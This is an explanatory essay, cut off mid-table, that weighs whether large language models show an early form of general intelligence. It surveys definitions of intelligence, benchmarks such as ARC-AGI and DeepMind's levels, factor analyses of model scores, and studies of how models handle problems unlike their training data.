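When a large model picks up a task from ten examples in a prompt, it might be working out most of the task, or it might only need a hint about which of its abilities to use. The user sees the same thing in both cases. Adapting from a few examples is therefore evidence of an early form of general intelligence only if we know how much of the solution the model took from pre-training.

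Chollet's position is also milder than Bach's in that his formula barely penalises a system for knowledge irrelevant to the task. If a model had read the whole internet and then solved a puzzle unlike anything on the internet, its reading would hardly count against it.

Nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real system, because there is no general way to find the length of a shortest program and Chollet calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. Instead he designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that tries to hold priors and experience fixed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles call only for knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

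### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Chen and colleagues think it does not, and they support this with their example of the chess master who took ten years. Chollet's definition also implies that a machine built with the ability to do every job people do would have an intelligence close to zero. It would have nothing left to generalise to, so G would be close to zero for every task. Chollet accepts this and says that such a system "would score poorly". Most people would find it strange to call that machine unintelligent.

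*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, takes a middle position. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. The other doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would not object much, since he says his definition is not the "one true" one and offers it as a guide for research. He also mentions efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk, but puts information efficiency first because he thinks it is the most useful angle for AI research at present. That is a reason for researchers to measure information efficiency, but it does not settle what "intelligence" means.

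The sceptic can give up their own definition of intelligence and still keep most of the argument. Chen and colleagues' definition covers human tasks such as learning an unfamiliar card game from a single explanation and learning a new job within a few months. A system that needs 10,000 games to learn what a person learns in ten cannot do the first of these, however well it ends up playing. So learning quickly matters even to someone who defines intelligence by competence alone.

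But the sceptic must then accept that if a model can learn new things about as fast as a person can, it doesn't matter that it took a vast amount of text to get there. This seems the better way to frame the dispute, because it replaces an argument about the meaning of a word with a question that an experiment can answer.

### Coverage as a rival explanation

Chollet's reasoning suggests an explanation of all three properties that does not involve general intelligence. Models may do well because their training data already contain problems like most of those that people set. The web holds an enormous number of essays, contracts, exam answers and sorting programs. If so, models look general because the data are broad. Developers would need few labelled examples because other people have already written the equivalent, and adaptation would be easy because the examples only have to pick out something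 the model has already learned.

Chollet, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, compares a language model to a database of millions of small programs, and a prompt to a search query. He describes the database as "continuous and interpolative", so a query can also return something between the stored programs. That would explain why a model can write an essay on a subject nobody has written about, in a style that many people have used.

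*François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* reproduces remarks in which Chollet contrasts retrieving programs for known tasks with adapting to novelty, which he says language models cannot do. He makes an exception for models inside a search loop, where software has the model produce many candidate answers and checks them. This exception has become important because developers now routinely run models inside software that lets the models try things, keep notes and revise, so a claim about a model alone may not hold for the whole system.

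The two explanations lead to different expectations on each of the three questions:

| Question | If coverage explains the results | If models have a general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that differ in kind from the training data | Success falls as problems move away from the data, even when they are no harder | Success depends on how hard a problem is, so an easy problem stays easy when it is strange |
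| Rare facts and skills | Both stay hard unless developers add data about them | Facts may be missing, but the model can follow a rare procedure once someone describes it |
| New tasks | A few examples are enough only where the data already covered the task | A few examples are enough for unfamiliar tasks too |

Comparing a model's performance on common and rare problems is informative only if difficulty is held constant, because everyone does worse on harder problems and rare problems are often hard. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) derives its expectations from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next word. Given two equally complex tasks, a model should do worse on the one that is rarer in internet text. Even when only one answer is right, as in forming an acronym from a series of words, a model should do better if that answer is a likely piece of text. The probability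 of the input should also matter, but less. A system that had simply learned the rule for acronyms would show none of these effects.

Rare facts do little to decide between the two explanations, because intelligence cannot supply a fact the learner has never encountered. Rare skills are more informative, because a capable learner can often work them out from a description.

One weakness of the coverage explanation is that it can account for any success after the fact. If a model solves a strange problem, a sceptic can always suppose that the training data contained something similar, and outsiders cannot check. The explanation is useful only if its defenders say before the test which problems they think the data covers.

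It is also unclear how much of a problem the training data must contain for the problem to count as covered. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 elementary skills from abundant examples. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four of them. No collection of text comes near to holding several worked examples of every set of four, so a model that could reliably combine any four on request would be doing something that Chollet's store of cases cannot do. The data would still have covered every ingredient, but the same is true of most human inventions, so that kind of coverage would be no objection to general intelligence. Coverage is an objection only if it means that the data must contain something close to the whole problem.

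### Reports from people who build models

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, describes progress in a way that fits the strong form. In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* he agrees that language models are more general than earlier systems, which could predict house prices or play Go but not both. He attributes this to the public web, which contains a lot of information on many topics. Once developers had used nearly all of it, progress became piecemeal. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers find or generate text about it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To make a model good at using a web browser, they build "RL gyms", simulated environments where it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks by reinforcement learning.

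Ng contrasts this with people, who have read and practised far less but can take on a far wider range of tasks. One of his examples is that models struggle to use simple websites reliably. That example is now dated, given GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0, but the score doesn't refute him, because practice in such gyms should raise scores.

A defender of the early-form claim can reply that human expertise is piecemeal too. Doctors spend years on wards and pilots spend many hours in simulators, and no one concludes that they lack general intelligence. Developers may also use gyms to make a model dependable at tasks it can already partly do, in which case the gyms reflect customers' expectations more than limits on what models can learn. Ng's account would be much stronger evidence if he reported how much practice a model needs for each new skill and whether practice in one gym improves performance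 in others, but he gives no figures. His letter is about how models improve, and he expects the piecemeal work, together with the limited generalisation that models do show, to keep progress rapid.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, went further in November 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests yet made baffling mistakes in ordinary use. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and, when told about that, bring back the first.

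Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more. He suspects developers also draw on public tests when choosing training material, which would make scores rise faster than general ability.

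One reply is that evolution has given people a long training too. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement, but says it cannot explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, since neither existed until recently. He infers that people may have a better way of learning. This inference is too quick, because Chollet counts simple arithmetic and geometry among the abilities people are born with, so a learner of mathematics does not start from nothing. Programming is a better example for Sutskever, although it too may draw on older abilities, such as following the steps of a plan.

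Sutskever offered no measurements and described the gap as "super obvious". His company depends on the idea that scaling up current methods will not be enough, so he has a stake in this view, just as Brockman and Huang have one in the opposite view. His remark is also almost a year old. In the spring of 2026, when top models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard test software, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Because Chollet named the test in advance, he should give this result some weight. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "great and impressive", though not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability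 is.

### Whether people are general

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His favourite example is chess, which he says people play badly because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

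*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, with LeCun as a co-author) develops the point using chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but it is not especially hard to write a program that plays far better. We call him good at chess only because we compare him with other people. We fail to notice most of our limitations because we rarely attempt things we cannot do.

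Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean doing well at every possible problem. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large models both approximately qualify. He also thought it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly, given that their brains evolved for hunting and gathering. He was defending the concept rather than the state of the technology, and about a month later, in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos.

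Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is certainly true. Consider rules that assign a yes or no to each combination of answers to thirty yes-or-no questions. There are about a billion combinations, and the shortest description of almost every such rule is the full list of a billion answers. No person could learn a rule like that, but nobody has any reason to. Chollet makes a similar point about the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Our universe, with its particular laws of physics, does not present us with all of them.

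Chollet, who agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised, gives a better example. When people look at a handful of points and try to find the shortest route through all of them, they come close to the best answer. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Our ancestors often needed short routes but had no use for long ones. People, like large models, do well where their past has prepared them and badly elsewhere. So doing worse on unfamiliar problems can't by itself disqualify a large model from having general intelligence. What matters is how steeply its performance declines and how far from familiar problems the decline begins.

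Hassabis's definition seems too broad. Chollet's program that copies the most similar stored case could also learn any game, given enough memory and data. If that makes a system general, almost any learning system is general, and the word is no longer useful. People differ from the program in how little time and data they need, which supports Chollet's view. Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is the stronger part of his reply, because it concerns what people have done with limited resources, far from anything evolution prepared them for.

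If LeCun is right that people do not have general intelligence, models cannot have an early form of a general intelligence found in people. Chen and colleagues anticipated this view, and a commenter at Daily Nous quotes their response that it is coherent and interesting but "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That is a fair reason to leave it out of a short article, but their conclusion then holds only for readers who take human intelligence as the standard.

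Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the capacity to learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They describe this as close to Chollet's definition, but they reject the word "general" and his advice to compare machines with people. The comparison is harder to drop than they suggest. Measuring the speed of learning requires choosing a set of tasks, and they admit that they have not defined which tasks count as useful. Chollet has to make the same choice when he sets V, and he gives weight to the tasks that matter to people.

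## The case that generality comes in degrees and can be measured

Measuring general intelligence requires choosing which tasks count. Some researchers make that choice openly by listing the abilities they consider essential and comparing models with people on each one. They see general intelligence as a profile of strengths and gaps, and as something a system can have more or less of. On this view, an "early form" of general intelligence is a position on a scale, and people can use measurements to debate whether a model has reached it.

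### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. It rates systems on what they can do, regardless of how they do it. Its two axes are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. A system counts as narrow if it handles a clearly limited set of tasks, and as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

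| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems (2023 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, filters for abusive comments | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
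| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

From the Competent level upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question. A system rated Competent at translation has to match the median person who can translate, which is much harder than matching the median person.

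Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, they judged that chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI". A revision two years later renamed the fourth level, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings.

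The dispute over whether AGI has arrived is partly about which of these levels to call AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging and OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most paid work at Exceptional, three levels higher. They also criticise Agüera y Arcas and Norvig for counting how many kinds of task a model attempts but not how well it does them, since a model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) calls the lowest of its three levels "Embryonic AGI" and places current systems there. But it describes such systems as usually matching or beating people on specific benchmark tasks, and that description alone doesn't establish generality, because it also fits a chess program.

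The weak point of the DeepMind scale is the word "most". Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks belong on the list or what proportion a system must pass. They say only that the proportion should be very high but probably below 100%, because people also fail at some tasks. Suppose a model is Competent at six out of every seven text tasks and at nothing else. It is Competent at 60% of a list with 70 text tasks and 30 others, but at 34% of a list with 40 text tasks and 60 others. Its rating could drop even though the model is the same.

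This scale also treats generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) noted that systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging by the DeepMind standard.

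### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing list of cognitive abilities. It defines AGI as a system whose cognitive abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus, who criticised earlier claims that AGI had arrived, is a co-author.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by giving people many tests and seeing which scores correlate. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version lists sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They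 gave each of their ten abilities a weight of 10%.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a new puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing a list in mind | 2 | 4 |
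| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores come from sets of tasks that a person can mark by hand, each with its own small weight. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, and half marks for finding rules. It got no marks for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated sorting rule from "right" or "wrong" feedback. Adaptation counts for only 1% of the total, although it is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

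GPT-5's most striking score is its zero for long-term memory storage. The tests check, for instance, whether a model can recall the name of a person the user introduced yesterday, or write a document in a format the user explained earlier in the week. Developers can work around this weakness by putting huge amounts of material into each prompt or by connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long prompts take a lot of computation and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience, and that search tools only fetch facts from a database.

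Other researchers would give some credit for the workarounds. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's follow-up to its levels, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose what is inside and the parts may not be separable. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, the software around it in a test, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If that software keeps notes between sessions, the system could score above zero on memory storage even though the model alone would score zero.

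The project's website shows scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published one for a 2026 model. Much of the progress since GPT-5 would hardly affect the total, because GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and perfect reasoning would add only three points. Large gains would have to come from memory, speed and vision.

Forrester, a consultancy, complains in its opinion piece *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Marcus helped to write this definition but argued in September 2026 from a different list of ten requirements, some of which sound more like superintelligence. The complaint about consistency is fair, but showing that GPT-6 Astra meets the definition would require scoring it on all ten abilities the definition covers.

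### How to average ten scores

When we add up ten scores, we assume that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves doubt this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would be badly impaired.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a whole family of averages. If s_i is a system's score on ability i, as a fraction of full marks, and n is the number of abilities, then

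AGI_p = [ (1/n) × Σ s_i^p ]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the nth root), and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more a weak score pulls the result down. Fourati's final measure is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ × ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

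Consider a system with nine abilities at 90% and one at 1%. Its ordinary average is (9 × 90 + 1) / 10, or about 81%. Its harmonic mean is 10 / (9/0.9 + 1/0.01) = 10/110, or about 9%. The choice of average can also change which of two systems looks more general:

| System | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 1% | 81% | 9% |
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 50% |
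| All ten abilities at 50% | 50% | 50% |

Fourati's measure lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (The GPT-5 scores he used add up to 58%, but the December 2025 version of the definition gives 57%.) GPT-5 scores roughly three times as high as GPT-4 on his scale, instead of twice as high, but both models are much further from 100%.

The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero would make every average with p at or below 0 equal to zero, so he replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the same ten scores would give GPT-5 about 36%. No memory test could distinguish a true ability of one millionth from one of 1%, so the roughly 12-point difference comes from an arbitrary choice.

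To support his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in the ARC series, and that GPT-4 got about 6% on another hard benchmark. These scores are closer to the results of his measure than to the ordinary average. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, and a harder or easier test would have given different ones. He also got 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, on a set of 17 benchmarks, but this doesn't mean that it is nearly three times as general as GPT-5. That set includes no test of long-term memory storage, and Fourati warns that such a score describes only the abilities tested.

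The weights matter less than the type of average. The standard list of sixteen broad abilities treats memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also combined them and weighted the remaining nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, but that adapting the tests and setting the weights and pass mark involved later choices, which people who use the score should disclose.

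Which average is better depends on how people use the system. If they give it many separate jobs that each rely on one ability, the ordinary average is a reasonable guide to how often it will succeed. If it has to run a long project that needs every ability, its weakest ability may determine whether it succeeds. Critics who say that AGI requires remembering and learning on the job are thinking of such long projects.

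### Do abilities rise together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists a reason to summarise human intelligence in one number. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains this pattern. If language models' abilities also rise together, it could be a sign that a general faculty is developing in them.

Factor analysis is the usual way to look for one. It treats each test score, after putting all tests on the same scale, as

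score on test i = λ_i × (general factor) + (whatever is specific to test i)

where the "loading" λ_i is how strongly the test reflects the factor. The share of all the variation in scores that the factor explains is the average of λ_i².

David Ilić first posted a factor analysis of language models in 2023. In the later version with Gilles Gignac, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), twelve tests had loadings of 0.64 to 0.96 on a general factor, with a mean of 0.81. That factor explained 65.6% of the variance. One factor alone did not fit the data well, so Ilić and Gignac added a smaller one for specialist knowledge and for reading and writing.

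Later analyses gave similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The share was also 75% in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), which used eight tests in Danish. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that one component captured about half the variance in a larger and more varied collection of benchmarks, and that every benchmark contributed positively to it. Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. It now combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of capability.

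The *ADELE technical blog* notes that a 2023 study by Burnell and others found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) rather than one. Such results depend on which models and tests the researchers choose.

### Scale as the explanation

Even a strong common factor would not show that models have a general faculty. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both increase with age. Differences in size and training resources could similarly make models' scores on different tests rise together. A company with ten times the computing power can train a bigger network on more text, and can also buy more practice data for mathematics, programming and anything else its customers or rivals might judge it on.

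Scale alone could produce a large shared component. Suppose ten abilities are unrelated except that each improves with scale, and that scale accounts for three-quarters of the variance between models on each. Any two of them will then have a correlation of 0.75. When every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the largest component explains (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of the variance, which here is (1 + 9 × 0.75) / 10, or 77.5%. That is about what the study of 156 models found, although no skill in this example helps any other.

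There is direct evidence that scale matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that in the 29-model study that found three factors, the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Size alone would account for about half the variation in that factor (0.70² = 0.49). Hendrycks and colleagues cite two further studies, one of them by Ilić and Gignac, in which capabilities were highly correlated with the computing power used for pre-training. Release date has a similar effect because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

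Even if the scale explanation is right, a defender of the early-form claim can reply that scaling up a large model improves many abilities at once. Deep Blue with a thousand times more computing power would have played better chess but still could not have read a contract. This difference supports the claim that the *method* is general. Whether the models are general in a stronger sense depends on whether improving one skill also improves others without extra data for them. Correlations across a leaderboard can't settle that. A better test would compare models of the same size and date, or train one model further on a single skill and see what else changes.

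Another limitation of factor analysis is that it uses only differences between models, so a test that every model fails contributes nothing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage. If a thousand models all did the same, researchers could find a near-perfect general factor in the remaining tests without noticing the gap.

### Jaggedness

Jaggedness means very uneven ability, where a system is strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes current AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and says the gaps are partly in raw skills, so better surrounding software would not close all of them. Jaggedness is compatible with a strong common factor because factor analysis compares models with each other, not with people. Each new model could be better than the last at everything and still have much the same strengths and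 weaknesses relative to a human.

A single score is hard to interpret when a system is much better at some tasks than others. A system that does everything slightly more than half as well as an educated adult could score 57%, and so could GPT-5, whose abilities are uneven, but the two would be useful for quite different things. A score of 57% also doesn't mean that a system is more than halfway to AGI, particularly if the remaining 43 points include the hardest problems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four, and that the steps on an index like Epoch AI's depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ.

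Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, while Burnell and colleagues give no total. They divide cognition into ten faculties and propose plotting how a system compares on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. So far they have shown profiles only for imaginary systems, partly because good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) don't yet exist.

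One of their imaginary systems beats the median person on all ten faculties. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would do the same. Most people's abilities are a little uneven too, so a standard that forbids any weakness would exclude most of the people whose intelligence is supposed to define it. Chen and colleagues could fairly object to the standard for that reason.

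Models have larger gaps in their abilities than people do. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering what happened yesterday. No healthy adult has a profile like that, and neither does a child, who remembers yesterday's visitors long before learning calculus. If "early form" means a smaller version of the whole, as a child's abilities are of an adult's, GPT-5 was not one, because it had some adult abilities more or less complete and lacked another entirely.

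## How well models handle problems unlike their training data

A profile of abilities does not explain why a model is strong in some areas. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics could mean that it can solve any problem of that level, or that it has practised on so many problems that most test questions resemble one of them. To find out which, researchers need problems that differ in kind from the training data, and they can rarely be sure they have found any.

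Researchers usually test a machine learning model on data they held back from training. Nobody can do this cleanly with trillions of tokens of web text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out that benchmark questions often appear in training data, and that even rephrased copies, which a search for matching words would miss, can raise a model's score. Most companies also keep their training data secret. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial models without knowing their size, design or training data.

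A developer can prepare a model for a test without having the test questions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a method in which the developer has a model invent new tasks in the style of the test, solve them and check the solutions automatically. The developer then trains the model on the successful solutions and repeats the loop, which can produce millions of practice tasks. None of these tasks is a test question, so a search for contamination finds nothing. But the practice tasks may eventually include a close match for almost every test question, and Chollet's program, which copies the most similar stored case, would need such matches to succeed.

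### Familiar problems with a rule changed

One way round the difficulty is to change a rule in a task that models do well. Wu and colleagues did this with eleven tasks. In one, the models had to predict the output of programs in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, they had to judge whether a chess opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions.

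The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, so 14 + 57 makes 72 instead of 71. A model might fail because it has misread the instruction, so Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question that depended on the same rule, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9.

| Base | GPT-4, sums right | GPT-4, next number right | Sums right after 16 worked examples |
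|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23% | 90% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38% | 91% | 87% |
| 16 | 63% | 100% | 89% |

GPT-4 did much better at sums in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the web contains far more examples of them. Sums in base 8 should, if anything, be a little harder than sums in base 9, because they have slightly more digits. The results therefore fit the explanation that models do better on tasks their training data covers well.

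The right-hand column shows better results. GPT-4 got 88% of base 9 sums right when the prompt included sixteen worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, so it could adapt much of its skill with examples to follow. Models that did better on the standard version of a task also tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that a model can do some of each. They suggest, without testing it, that people would also be slower under unfamiliar rules but would solve the problems given enough time.

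*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changes the wording of school arithmetic problems but keeps the rules. It takes 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of such problems, replaces the names and numbers with blanks, and fills in the blanks to make 50 versions of each question. Other versions add two conditions, or a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem with such a remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

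| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma2-9b | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The results from changing only names and numbers are weak support for this, because GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Even the larger drops for small models are disputable, because a model that gets 87% of such questions right in the long run will typically score about three points above or below that on any set of 100. Critics led by Desi Ivanova argued that the original analysis ignored this uncertainty, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not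 statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

Chance cannot explain why GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points when an irrelevant remark was added to the questions. Some of the questions are arguably misleading, though. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and o1-preview didn't count the donated items. A pupil who trusts teachers not to include irrelevant details might do the same, and Mirzadeh and colleagues give no pupils' scores for comparison.

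The remark lowered o1-preview's score by only 15 points, and extra conditions did not change its score. o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. All these models are now two or more years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a model of late 2026 would do on the problem about Oliver's kiwis.

### Tracing answers back to documents

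Tests with altered problems show that models do better on problems like those in their training data, but they don't show what models learn from that data. A model that writes "3 × 7 = 21" may have memorised that line, or it may have learned to multiply from many other examples. Ruis and colleagues tried to find out which by tracing models' answers back to the training documents behind them. They had access to the training data because several of them worked at Cohere, which made the two models they studied.

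The ideal experiment would remove one document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answer became less likely. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the result with a formula:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's error on the document, and f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its answer. ∇ is how a quantity changes when the model's parameters change slightly. Training on a document moves the parameters in some direction, and the document's influence is high if that direction also makes the answer more likely. H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. An influence of 1 means that the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely. As a check, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning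 data and trained it again. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

They then ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. In the 500 most influential documents, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was given more obscure questions. They found the answers to two of the mathematical questions there for the smaller model and none for the larger. Absence from the data does not fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found steps of the solution in less influential documents.

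The influential documents contained methods for solving the problems. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of the line through two points, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). For every one, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that show how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers.

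The model is doing more than recalling answers, because it can apply the method to numbers that no document contains. But its ability is not fully general, because documents that influenced one kind of problem mostly did not influence the others. The model seems to need teaching material for each kind. That would also explain GPT-4's trouble with base 9. GPT-4 had learned to carry at ten from many examples in its training text, and it had to change that procedure to work in base 9.

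The study sampled only five million documents, a small part of the training data, so the answers might be in rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the influential documents were so clearly relevant and because sums with small numbers are among the most common kinds of mathematics. They also left out the effect of fine-tuning. They chose only kinds of problem that a model already got right at least 80% of the time, so their results do not show what a model does when it has no method to reuse.

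### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed his coloured-grid puzzles to test solvers on problems unlike those they have seen before. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver has to work out the method from a few examples instead of looking it up. The series, now called ARC-AGI, has had three versions. The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps the official scores.

| Version | What the test-taker does | Early scores | Best score listed by November 2026 |
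|---|---|---|---|
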